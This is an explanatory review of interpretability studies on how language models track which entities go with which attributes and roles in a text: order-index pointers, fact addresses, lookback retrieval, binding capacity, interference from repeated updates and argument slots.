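These steps might pass along the object itself, the letter on the box, or the place in the list. A patching experiment can distinguish the place from the other two. The main text puts a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z and asks about Box X, so the right answer is "document". The other text puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C and asks about Box C. If researchers copy a group's output from the other text into the main one and the group carries the object, the answer should become "computer". If the group carries the place, the answer should become "cross", the third object in the main text, which does not appear in the other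 text. The Position Detectors and Position Transmitters mainly carried the place, and the Value Fetchers carried the object. The Structure Readers fit none of the three possibilities and are named only for where they attend. Removing them from the full model lowered accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.58.

Prakash and colleagues also tested what the heads count. When they added filler at the start or end of the second text, or between an object and its box, the patched answer still matched the predicted place in 34 to 38 per cent of cases. When they added another statement about a box at the start and based their prediction on the model ignoring it, the match rate fell to 25 per cent, as expected if the model counts statements. It fell to 18 per cent when they changed the relevant statement to "the wheel is not in Box G". They tentatively concluded that the model numbers the links between objects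 and boxes from the start of the text and also tracks the kind of link. All of these scores are low, so the evidence is weak.

LLaMA-7B still uses this procedure after fine-tuning. The researchers tested three fine-tuned versions, one trained on conversations and two on arithmetic, and the same 72 heads reproduced between 88 and 97 per cent of each version's accuracy. The arithmetic versions scored 0.82 on the box task, well above the original model. Copying the output of their Value Fetchers into the original raised its score to the same level. Fine-tuning had apparently improved the model's existing retrieval by order.

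### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, described this kind of retrieval in more general terms. In a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information, such as the order index of a name, into the vectors of two tokens. The copy in the earlier token, called the address, sits next to information the model may need later, called the payload. The copy in the later token is called the pointer. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, and when these match, the head brings the payload to the later token. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would produce this arrangement because a model processes a text before it reaches the question, so it is useful to store information with an address and fetch it when needed.

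The stories are about what people believe. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. According to the instructions, characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. The model should answer "beer" when asked "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains.

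Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers about 95 per cent of such questions correctly. According to the researchers, it first numbers each name, container and drink by order of mention. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second. It then performs two lookbacks.

The binding lookback identifies the drink the question is about. While reading, the model copies the indices of Bob and the bottle into the vector at "beer", where they form the address (1, 1). The payload next to it is the index of beer, 1. "Coffee" gets the address (2, 2) and the payload 2. A question about Bob and the bottle gives the final token the pointer (1, 1), which matches the address at "beer", so the model retrieves the index 1.

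In the answer lookback, the index that the final token has just received serves as a pointer to the first drink, and the payload is the word "beer". A question about Bob and the cup would produce the pointer (1, 2), which matches neither address, consistent with the answer "unknown".

The researchers tested each stage with 80 pairs of stories, using only questions that the model had answered correctly. In the answer lookback experiment, the right answer in the main story was "coffee", the second drink. The other story mentioned the queried character and container first, and its answer was "tea". The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the other story into the main one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector held the drink itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong in both stories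 but was the first drink in the main one. Between those layers, the vector held a pointer to the first drink, which later layers used to find the answer in the main story.

Another experiment tested the claim that the model makes two copies. The researchers replaced the vectors at the names and containers with those from a story that mentions them in the opposite order. The model computes both the address and the pointer from these vectors, so the two should still match and the answer should stay the same, which it mostly did. When the researchers also froze the vectors at the drinks, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink. The replacement had this effect between layers 20 and 34.

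| Layers | Token | What the vector encodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers | Their order indices |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The indices of the name and container, and of the drink |
| 34–52 | Final token | The index of the right drink |
| After 56 | Final token | The drink itself |

Some stories add that one character can observe the other, so that Bob also knows what is in Carla's cup. Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookback in these stories. The sentence about who can see whom receives its own marker, and later tokens use a copy of that marker to fetch something from the sentence. The researchers suspect that this payload is the order index of the character being watched, but stories with two characters cannot settle it. More generally, when there are only two of everything, an index that means "second" cannot be distinguished from any other mark with two values.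 The counting is clearer in the lists of seven boxes.

The pointer and address may share more than information about order. The heads that Lee and colleagues examined also matched on the object named in the question, and swapping both parts of the keys moved most of the attention to the wrong box.

### Fact addresses

If the final token holds a pointer that depends only on order, the same pointer should work in any text. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, turned this into an equation and tested it in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, all in versions tuned to follow instructions. Let C be a text that states a list of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Let q be a question about the text, and let p be the place in the list of the fact that q asks about. The vector at the last token of the question, after a suitable middle layer, should then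 be

h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + ε.

The first term, c_C, is the context offset, which is the same for every question about that text. The second, a_p, is the fact address, which is the same for every text. The last, ε, is an error that should be small. On this hypothesis, later layers take the answer from the p-th fact in the current text.

If the equation holds, subtracting the vector for the question about Alice from the vector for the question about Bob cancels the context offset and leaves a₂ − a₁, whatever the names and foods. Zhou calls the average of this difference over many texts the ordinal vector. On new names, the difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the ordinal vector, with mean cosines of 0.93 in Qwen, 0.88 in Gemma and 0.92 in Llama, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. When Bob's fact came first, the difference changed sign, as predicted, with cosines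 of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85.

Zhou tested whether the vector controls the answer using lists of four facts, because with only two, any disturbance that changes the answer will lead to the other food. Suppose a new list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth" and the question is about Petra. Zhou added the ordinal vector from the first fact to the second to the vector at the last token. This ordinal vector came entirely from other texts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer "amaranth". The test covered all twelve moves from one place to another, in 12,288 cases for each model. For comparison, Zhou replaced the vector at the last token with the one the model computes when the question is about the other fact. This gives a ceiling for how far changing that single vector can move the answer.

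| Share of answers that name the intended fact (%) | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector from other texts | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Ceiling | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |
| Random direction of the same length | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The result is strong for Qwen and only partial for the other two. Most of the shortfall in Llama comes from the assumption that texts share one set of addresses that add to an offset. In a second test, on a smaller set of prompts, Zhou moved the whole vector at the last token from one text to another. If the question in the first text was about its third fact, the model should answer with the third fact of the second text. It did so in 80.9 per cent of cases in Qwen, 72.0 in Gemma and 51.3 in Llama. On the same prompts, the ordinal vector alone reached 55.5, 44.3 and 25.8 per cent. So even in Llama the vector often holds the place in the list, but not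 always in a form that one fixed addition can change. With addresses estimated on other texts, the equation explained 66 per cent of the variation between questions about the same text in Qwen, 29 in Gemma and 49 in Llama.

The address might encode the position of the name rather than the position of the fact, since in these lists the second fact is also about the second name. Zhou separated the two with sentences such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", where Carol is the third name but the subject of the second fact. When the two orders disagreed, the vector lay closer to the address for the order of facts in 99.2 per cent of questions in Qwen and 96.2 per cent in both Gemma and Llama. An ordinal vector chosen by the order of facts produced the intended answer in 65.3, 34.0 and 12.1 per cent of cases, while one chosen by the order of names never did.

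Further controls ruled out other explanations. With filler between the facts, the ordinal vector led the model to the fact with the right order more often than to the fact at the right distance in tokens, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. A vector estimated on sentences about eating worked nearly as well for sentences about owning animals or visiting cities, once Zhou adjusted its length. Cutting off the end of a list barely changed the direction from the first address to the addresses of the remaining facts. This last result supports the idea that the model numbers facts as it reads, because numbers counted back from the end would have changed.

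The address exists only for part of the computation. In Gemma, the ordinal vector worked in 44.3 per cent of cases at layer 22 and in none at layer 23. In Zhou's example, the first fact of the text is about apple crumble and the second about pear tart, and the vector comes from a different text whose second fact is about baked trout. Inserting the vector at layer 22 made the model answer "pear tart". Inserting it at layer 33 produced "baked apple crumble", because by then the vector carried "baked", the first word of the other text's answer. The lookback experiments found the same sequence in a much larger model, first a pointer and then the word it retrieves.

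Zhou also tracked the address through training, using ten snapshots of the open model OLMo-2-7B. After 5 billion tokens of training text, the difference between the vectors for questions about two people was nearly the same whichever person came first (cosine 0.98), which suggests that the vector encoded only the name in the question. The model answered only 1.3 per cent of questions correctly at that point, so relying on names was hardly a rival way of finding the answer. By 42 billion tokens the cosine had fallen to −0.61, so the vector mostly encoded order, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly, compared with 92.4 per cent for the released model. The ordinal vector's effect on the answers at layer 16 peaked at 50.1 per cent after 210 billion tokens and was 33.1 per cent in the released model, partly because the layers that share the address shifted during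 training.

### An ordinal in place of a role

The order index strengthens the evidence for role-filler independence. The same index works for any name, food or relation, and when researchers move it into a new text, the model uses it to retrieve content from that text. The evidence for causal use is also strong, because patching at each stage of the retrieval changes the answer as the account predicts.

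But an ordinal is an odd kind of role because it depends on the order in which the text states the facts. Bob is the eater in "Bob eats the pear" wherever the sentence appears, whereas his fact address changes from second to first if the text states his fact before Alice's. In logical notation, Eats(Bob, pear) is the same expression anywhere in a list.

A defender of the symbolic reading can answer that memory addresses in a computer are just as arbitrary. A program may store a value in any free location, and the location's number matters only because other operations can use it to find the value. On this comparison, the ordinal is the location of a record, and the roles have to be inside the record. The order index doesn't supply them, although Zhou found that with facts such as "Alice loves Bob" the vector also encodes which of the two people the question asks for.

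A program can write a new value into an old location, but an ordinal only records a fact's place in the order of mention. If a text says that Bob lives in Thailand and later that he moved to Peru, the second statement gets a new number, and the numbering doesn't show that it replaces the first. The scheme also needs a distinguishable address for every fact, and Zhou found that the later addresses get closer together as the list grows.

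## What fails when there are twenty pairs instead of two

Most of the evidence for retrieval by order comes from lists of two to seven items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to twenty and found that the code for an item's place stays precise at both ends but becomes less precise in the middle. This fits Zhou's observation that later addresses crowd together. Models can still answer correctly because they also search by the words themselves.

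The researchers studied nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the ten tasks joined two or three items in a group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". They ran all nine models on two of the tasks, and ran two of the smaller models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b, on all ten.

### Position, name and pointer

Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could find "tea". The positional mechanism locates Tim in the fourth group and retrieves the food or drink from that group. This is the retrieval by order index that earlier studies had found. The lexical mechanism searches for the group that contains the name "Tim". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the word "tea" and follows it to that word in the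 text.

All three lead to "tea", so we can't tell from the question alone which one the model uses. The researchers therefore wrote a counterfactual text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Its answer is "pie". They copied the vector at its last token into the run on the original text, just before the layer at which the model retrieves its answer.

| What the copied vector carries | Answer in the original text |
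|---|---|
| A place in the list (the second group) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the answer comes earlier in its group than the word mentioned in the question. The model doesn't need it for "What does Tim love?", because it can store the name "Tim" in the vector at "tea", where a later search for "Tim" will find it. For "Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim", which comes before "tea". Attention only looks backwards, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, and a search for "tea" can't find it. The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" into the vector at "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model picks up this pointer from the earlier "tea", passes it to the last token and follows it back to "Tim".

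Blocking attention between chosen tokens gave results that fit this account. Without any blocking, the model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly. When the answer came first in its group, stopping the word in the question from attending to its earlier mention in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer came later in its group, accuracy was still 90 per cent even when the word in the question could not attend to any item in the list at any layer. In that case the model can search with the word in the question and has no pointer to fetch first.

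The table's results would be the same whether the vector held a pointer to "pie" or already contained the answer "pie". To tell these apart, the researchers changed the counterfactual text so that Ann loves cod, a word absent from the original. A vector containing the answer should make the model output "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point at. The model did not output "cod", and its answers followed the positional signal instead. When the researchers copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model did output "cod". The model could therefore give a word absent from its text, so the earlier vector must have held a pointer.

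### The blur in the middle

In lists of twenty groups, the positional mechanism decided the patched answer almost alone when the copied place was at the start or end of the list. In the middle of the list its share dropped, to about 20 per cent of answers in Gemma-2-2b, and the other two mechanisms took over. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last. Both contributed when the answer was in the middle of a group of three.

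Many patched answers matched none of the predictions in the table. They clustered around the position indicated by the positional mechanism and became rarer with distance from it. A vector that meant "the tenth group" might produce an item from the ninth or eleventh. Linear probes were similarly imprecise. They easily identified the first and last groups from the model's vectors but confused the middle ones, and more so as the list grew.

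A text with twenty groups is also longer than one with three. To separate the two factors, the researchers padded the shorter texts with empty sentences until all the texts were the same length. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

The U-shaped pattern comes from a patched model in which the three signals point to different items. In ordinary text the signals agree, and when the researchers made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the item they both pointed to. An imprecise positional signal therefore need not cause wrong answers, because a name or a pointer can correct it.

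This changes what the earlier evidence shows about variables, because an order index looked like an abstract role, while the lexical and reflexive signals identify particular words. Searching by name is still a general procedure, since it works for any name, but the name has to be unique. Every item in these lists was distinct, so the experiments don't show what happens when two people called Ann love different drinks.

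### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula to predict how the three signals combine. Let p, l and r be the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to, and let n be the number of groups. The score of the item in group i is

Y(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_L(l) · [i = l] + w_R(r) · [i = r],

with σ(p) = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ.

N is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on p. Its spread σ varies with position, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of a single item. The weights and α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

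In the example with Ann and ale, p is 2, l is 1 and r is 3. "Jam" gets the peak of the bell curve. "Ale" gets the lexical bonus and "pie" gets the reflexive bonus, and each also gets the curve's value one place from its centre. "Tea", the right answer to the original question, gets only the curve's value two places from the centre.

The researchers patched Gemma-2-2b on the music festival task, 150 times for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r possible with twenty pairs. They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the averaged results and tested it on results they had held back. They scored its predictions by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 when they do not overlap.

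| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but no spread around p | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position alone, with spread | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
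| Position alone, no spread | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, against 0.44 for position alone and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Position alone does worse than guessing because it puts all its weight on one item and gets no credit when the model prefers that item's neighbour. Allowing for this spread to neighbouring items removes much of the deficit. Comparing 0.95 with 0.44 therefore overstates how much the lexical and reflexive terms add, though the table shows that each is necessary for some questions.

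With twenty groups the formula has 44 fitted numbers, and the researchers fitted it separately for each model, task and position of the answer. On the same task it scored between 0.92 and 0.94 for Qwen2.5-7b. Because the formula is a plain sum, it leaves out an interaction they observed. When the lexical signal pointed close to the positional one, the lexical contribution grew and the positional contribution shrank.

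Ordinary text isn't a bare list, so the researchers also tested Gemma-2-2b on a task about objects in boxes with filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The pattern held until the text was about ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional signal spread out. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group, while the second half kept more. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often fail to use information from the middle of a long text.

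### How many pairs a small model can hold

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, a preprint from the company Efficient Computation, measured how recall falls as the number of pairs grows. Each text listed entities, each with a one-word task, and ended with "The task for [entity] is:". They counted an answer as correct if the model ranked the right task word above all the other task words in the experiment. They defined a model's midpoint as the number of pairs at which its recall had fallen halfway from its one-pair level to chance.

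In eleven models of up to 3 billion parameters, the midpoint grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82. By this estimate, doubling a model's size multiplies its midpoint by about 1.8. The exponent's uncertainty interval runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so the midpoint might also grow in direct proportion to size. The eleven models come from only four families, and Ravulapalli and Chadha found the relation after collecting the data, so it still needs a test planned in advance.

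A coarser measurement covered 29 models of up to 12 billion parameters. The number of pairs at which recall dropped below halfway ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could register. Size alone didn't explain the range, since the threshold stayed between 3 and 6 across the Pythia family while the number of parameters grew 29-fold. Models built with recipes from before 2023 had a median of 3 pairs, and later models had a median of 16. A recipe includes the training data, optimiser and architecture, and the comparison can't show which of these matters.

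The recipe effect also disappeared among the models of up to 3 billion parameters once Ravulapalli and Chadha took size into account, although only three of those models were recent. The two measurements gave different results for the old GPT-2 models, which had a threshold of 3 in the coarser test but couldn't reliably recall even one pair in the other. More pairs also meant a longer text, and the study did not fully separate the effects of pair count and length. A model at its midpoint is far from reliable, since it has already lost half of its recall above chance.

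Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether individual errors in seven models could be predicted from the queried pair's position in the list or from how much the vectors of the different entities overlapped. Position alone scored between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, and adding overlap raised the score by less than 0.005. This supports the emphasis that Gur-Arieh and colleagues put on position, but the pattern of errors was different. Recall was best for early pairs and did not recover at the end of the list. The 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question may have removed the advantage of the last pairs, but the experiment didn't test this.

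### Interference from similar items

Each entity in those lists had one task, but interference is harder to escape when a text gives several values for the same item. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) borrows a memory test from psychology for proactive interference, in which old information gets in the way of recalling new information. Models read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", with updates to different categories mixed together. Each category received 3 to 400 values, and the model had to report the latest value of each.

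Accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, towards zero for most models. At first the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. With more updates they came from further back, and eventually some were values that had never appeared. The early errors resemble the near misses in patched lists of twenty pairs, although Wang and Sun did not examine the models' internals.

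To test whether the decline came from the length of the text, Wang and Sun kept the stream at 46 categories and a fixed number of updates, and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was nearly perfect when it had to report two categories and scored below 5 per cent when it had to report all 46, a fall that length can't explain. But the control varied the number of answers and not the number of competing values, so it is more direct evidence that retrieving more answers makes each one harder than that competing values interfere with one another.

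Telling the model to forget all earlier values of a category raised accuracy by only a few points, less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. Inserting a staged question and answer mid-stream made the earlier updates look like a finished task, and this worked much better. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. These experiments ended in May 2025.

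*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used a similar stream but asked about either the first value or the latest. All 39 models with complete results were better at recalling the first. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was about 25 per cent for the first value and 3 per cent for the latest. Larger models were better at recalling the first value, but size hardly predicted accuracy on the latest. Wang and Sun, by contrast, had found that larger models resist old values better. Chattaraj and Raj could only estimate the sizes of closed models, which may partly explain the disagreement.

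These tests record only answers, so they can't show whether a model failed because it attended to the wrong item or because it attended to the right one and misused it. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) separated these two causes in 15 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The models read a sequence of letters and judged whether each one matched the letter a set number of places earlier. When a model missed a true match, the attention heads that mattered most for the task were usually still attending to the right letter. They attended elsewhere in only 16 per cent of misses when the match was two places back, and in 7 or 8 per cent when it was three or four places back.

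Gong then intervened on the models and measured the effect on d′, which is 0 at chance and had a median of 0.91 at a distance of four. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised d′ by about 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of the competing letters raised it by 0.60. Errors in this task therefore come mainly from other items' content influencing the decision. The middle of a long list of pairs may be different, because the pointer itself is vague there. The result also doesn't transfer directly because judging whether two letters match differs from looking up a partner.

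### How much carries over to frontier models

The evidence for the three mechanisms comes from open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Patching requires access to a model's internal vectors, which companies don't normally give outsiders for their strongest models, so we don't know whether those models mix the mechanisms in the same way. There are reasons to expect differences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism became more effective as models in the Qwen family grew. Bogdan and Lindsey found that most models did nearly perfectly when each pair had its own sentence, so the frontier models that also handled two pairs on one word may have a way of binding that the open ones lack.

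The capacities of 3 to 24 pairs do not apply to the streams that Chattaraj and Raj used. GPT-5 recalled the first value of all 46 categories perfectly when each category had three values.

Interference persisted in the frontier models of 2025. Chattaraj and Raj gave each model a score out of about 188 for how well its accuracy held up as updates accumulated. GPT-5 scored 186 for first values and 99 for latest values, and OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, scored 186 and 22. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170, which shows that a language model can largely avoid this gap.

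*Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a more practical test. The researchers described planning problems in words, such as how to ship goods cheaply, and asked models to write programs that solve them. They use "binding" to mean putting each number from the text in its proper place in the program. When they increased the data from at most 10,000 tokens to roughly 30,000, without changing the structure of the problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83 to 68 per cent and that of the smaller GPT-5-Nano fell from 72 to 11. Both models had solved all the small shipping problems, so they knew the right formulation for those. When the researchers supplied the numbers in a file for the program to read, accuracy on the affected kinds of problem rose by 12 to 27 points. The models had to copy long tables as well as keep track of which number belonged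 where, so not every failure here is a failure of binding in the sense of pairing items.

Results on one hard retrieval test improved quickly during 2026. The test places eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them, identified by number. In March, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent on texts of about a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent on texts of more than half that length, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 per cent at a million. By September, according to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent on texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens. The higher score doesn't show that interference has disappeared, because eight items are far fewer than the hundreds of competing values in the update streams. But the requests are too alike for the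 model to find the right one by its wording, so it has to keep track of their order. It may do so with a more precise internal code for position, or by listing the requests in its written reasoning before it answers.

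## Relations and argument slots: who does what to whom

A shared tag is enough for "Alice lives in France" because only France can be a place to live. "Alice loves Bob" also requires argument structure, the second of the six requirements, because either person could be the one who loves. A shared tag is also not enough when a text states several relations about one person. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, a tag that links both cities to Jose doesn't distinguish his birthplace from his current home.

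### A grid of entities and relations

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui looked for codes that distinguish such relations. They made small tables of three entities and four relations, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini turn each table into a short story. One story is about a boot, a radio and a chair, and names the countries that make, design, import and ban each of them. The dataset has 1,000 stories in each of five subject areas.

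The researchers gave every attribute two numbers. The entity index shows whether the text introduced the entity first, second or third, and the relation index gives the relation's order in the same way. For example, the country that designs the radio has entity index 2 and relation index 2.

They then took the vectors at the attribute tokens in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mainly at layer 15, and looked for directions that predict the two numbers. They used partial least squares, which finds directions along which the vectors vary together with the labels. Principal component analysis, which had revealed the order index, ignores labels. Two to five directions in the 4,096-dimensional space gave near-perfect predictions, and adding more improved them little. On a plot of the best two, the attributes form a rough grid, with one axis separating them by entity and the other by relation.

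When every entity has the same four relations in the same order, a count of the attributes from one to twelve would also determine both indices. The researchers therefore built thirteen other patterns in which the relations differ between entities. One pattern gives Lee's birthplace and home, the cities that Rick likes and dislikes, and Ian's birthplace and the city he dislikes. The fit still explained about 95 per cent of the variation in the indices.

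### Cells and one-step shifts

An example adapted from the paper shows how a model could use the grid. Suppose the text says the table is manufactured in Australia and designed in Italy, and the brush is manufactured in China and designed in France. Each of the four countries occupies its own cell.

| | Relation 1: manufactured in | Relation 2: designed in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: table | Australia | Italy |
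| Entity 2: brush | China | France |

The researchers posed questions as analogies, such as "given like table to Australia, brush to?" A direct question would let the model search the text for the same words and copy what follows. The analogy never names the relation, so the model must infer from "table" and "Australia" that the question is about manufacture. In the proposed account, "Australia" supplies relation index 1 and "brush" supplies entity index 2. The final token combines them into the cell (2, 1), and the model answers "China".

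To map the cells, the researchers sampled 10,000 points on the plane of the two best directions. They moved the vector at an attribute, such as "France", across the plane and recorded the model's score for "France" on the question it answers. The score was highest in the attribute's cell, the region for its own pair of indices, and fell smoothly outside it. A few cells were missing in some subject areas, probably because two dimensions are too few to separate them all.

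The account also predicts the effect of shifting an index by one step. Adding the average difference between relation 2 and relation 1 to the vector at "Australia" in the question should make the final token point to the cell (2, 2), changing the answer to "France". Similarly, the answer to "given like brush to France, table to?" is "Italy", but shifting the entity index from 1 to 2 at the word "table" should change it to "France". That word is already in the question, but with three entities the new answer need not be.

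As predicted, the original answer's score fell and the expected answer's score rose in both models and all five subject areas. This happened whether the researchers shifted the relation index at the example, the entity index at the queried item, or either index at the final token. They measured changes in scores, so we don't know how often the model would have switched its answer.

As a control, they pushed the attributes' vectors by increasing amounts along the grid's directions and along random ones. Accuracy fell steeply along the grid and hardly changed along random directions, so the model relies on the grid's directions. The drop in accuracy doesn't show what those directions encode, though. The one-step shifts are better evidence of that, because each moves the model's answers toward one particular other cell.

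### Meaning, order and a competing result

The relation index might record only the order in which relations appear, or it might also reflect what they mean. To test this, the researchers wrote texts in which some relations were nearly synonymous. In one, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. In others, one relation differed from three similar ones. When the researchers projected the attributes onto the grid's directions, those with similar relations lay close together, and the boundary between the groups shifted depending on which relations were similar. Order alone would not produce this shift, so the relation axis reflects some meaning as well as order. However, similar relations were always adjacent in these texts, and this may account for part of the effect.

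The grid also lies in a different place for each subject area. Directions fitted to one area predicted the indices in another with uneven accuracy. Adding the average difference between the two areas' vectors for the same cell improved the predictions. But computing this correction requires knowing the cell in advance, so the correction can itself contain information about the index. In some cases the correction alone predicted the indices better than the uncorrected vectors did. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that "relation 2" is the same slot in every text.

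Zhou's experiments cast further doubt on the grid. In a regular grid, a step to another person plus a step to another relation should equal the step that changes both. Zhou tested this at the last token of the question, using texts such as "Alice eats the apple. Alice carries the pear", followed by the same two relations for Bob. A vector measured for the joint change produced the intended answer in 68.5 per cent of cases in Qwen, 57.1 in Gemma and 26.0 in Llama. The sum of the two separate steps did so in 43.8, 44.0 and 18.8 per cent.

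Zhou also put the four facts in two new orders. In one, Alice and eating still come first, so the entity and relation indices don't change, and the old step from Alice to Bob should still work if the indices form a grid. Over both orders, the old step gave the intended answer in only 9.0 per cent of cases in Qwen, while a step chosen by the facts' new places in the list gave it in 69.7 per cent. This fits the fact addresses described earlier better than it fits a grid.

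Both results may be correct, each for a different computation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui fitted their main grid to attributes in the text and posed their questions by analogy, while Zhou studied the end of a direct question. A model could store each attribute with both indices and still find it by its fact's place in the list when that is enough to answer the question. Partial least squares also selects whatever part of the vectors fits a grid, so it can find a grid in vectors that are mostly organised in another way.

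### The lover and the loved

The attributes in the grid are mostly cities, countries, jobs or objects, which no reader would confuse with the entity. Zhou tested argument slots in relations between people, using lists of three facts such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David. Emma loves Frank." Other lists were about trusting, helping, visiting or paying. Each question gives one person in a fact and asks for the other, as in "Whom does Alice love?" or "Who loves Bob?", so it specifies both a fact and a slot within it.

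Zhou averaged the vectors at the last token for each of the six combinations of fact and slot, then tested how well these averages predicted the vectors for new names. The test used held-out R², the share of the variation between questions about the same text that the averages explain. A simpler version predicted each vector as the sum of one vector for the fact and one for the slot. To intervene, Zhou added the average difference between two facts, two slots, or two combinations. Adding the slot difference to "Whom does Alice love?" should make the model answer "Alice", as if the question were "Who loves Bob?"

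| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², one average per combination of fact and slot | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| R², fact vector plus slot vector | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Intended answers after a change of fact (%) | 82 | 49 | 22 |
| Intended answers after a change of slot (%) | 52 | 65 | 34 |
| Intended answers after a change of both (%) | 79 | 54 | 34 |

Averages grouped by the person in the question explained nothing, and random directions produced the intended answer in at most 1.7 per cent of cases. The simpler version did nearly as well as the full one, so most of the code splits into a part for the fact and a part for the slot. Slot changes estimated on different relations also pointed in similar directions, with mean cosines between 0.77 and 0.88, so the slots for the one who loves and the one who trusts seem to have much in common.

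This is the most direct evidence so far for argument structure. It supports half of role-filler independence, since the code for the slot stays the same whoever fills it. Zhou didn't test the other half, whether the code for Alice stays the same in either slot, because the averages describe the question and not the vectors at "Alice" in the text. The edits also used only active sentences, in which the lover always comes before the loved, so a code for "the first person in the sentence" would have produced the same results.

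### Passives and other constructions

Separating the agent from the first-named person requires sentences in which the two differ. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) used pairs such as a doctor and a nurse in active and passive sentences, clefts (such as "It was the doctor who treated the nurse"), relative clauses and sentences about giving, with the agent named first as often as second. A linear probe on the vector at the end of the sentence recovered the role of one designated person in the pair with an accuracy of 0.989 in Qwen3.6-27B, 0.975 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.978 in Gemma-3-27B-IT. These vectors must therefore contain more than the order of the names.

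That probe was trained on sentences about the same pair of people it was tested on. If the model encodes roles separately from the people who fill them, a probe trained on doctors, nurses, teachers and students should also work for drivers and passengers. At the end of the sentence, it scored 0.28, well below chance. The researchers attributed this to the set-up, and the problem is probably that nothing in the vector marks which of two new people is the designated one.

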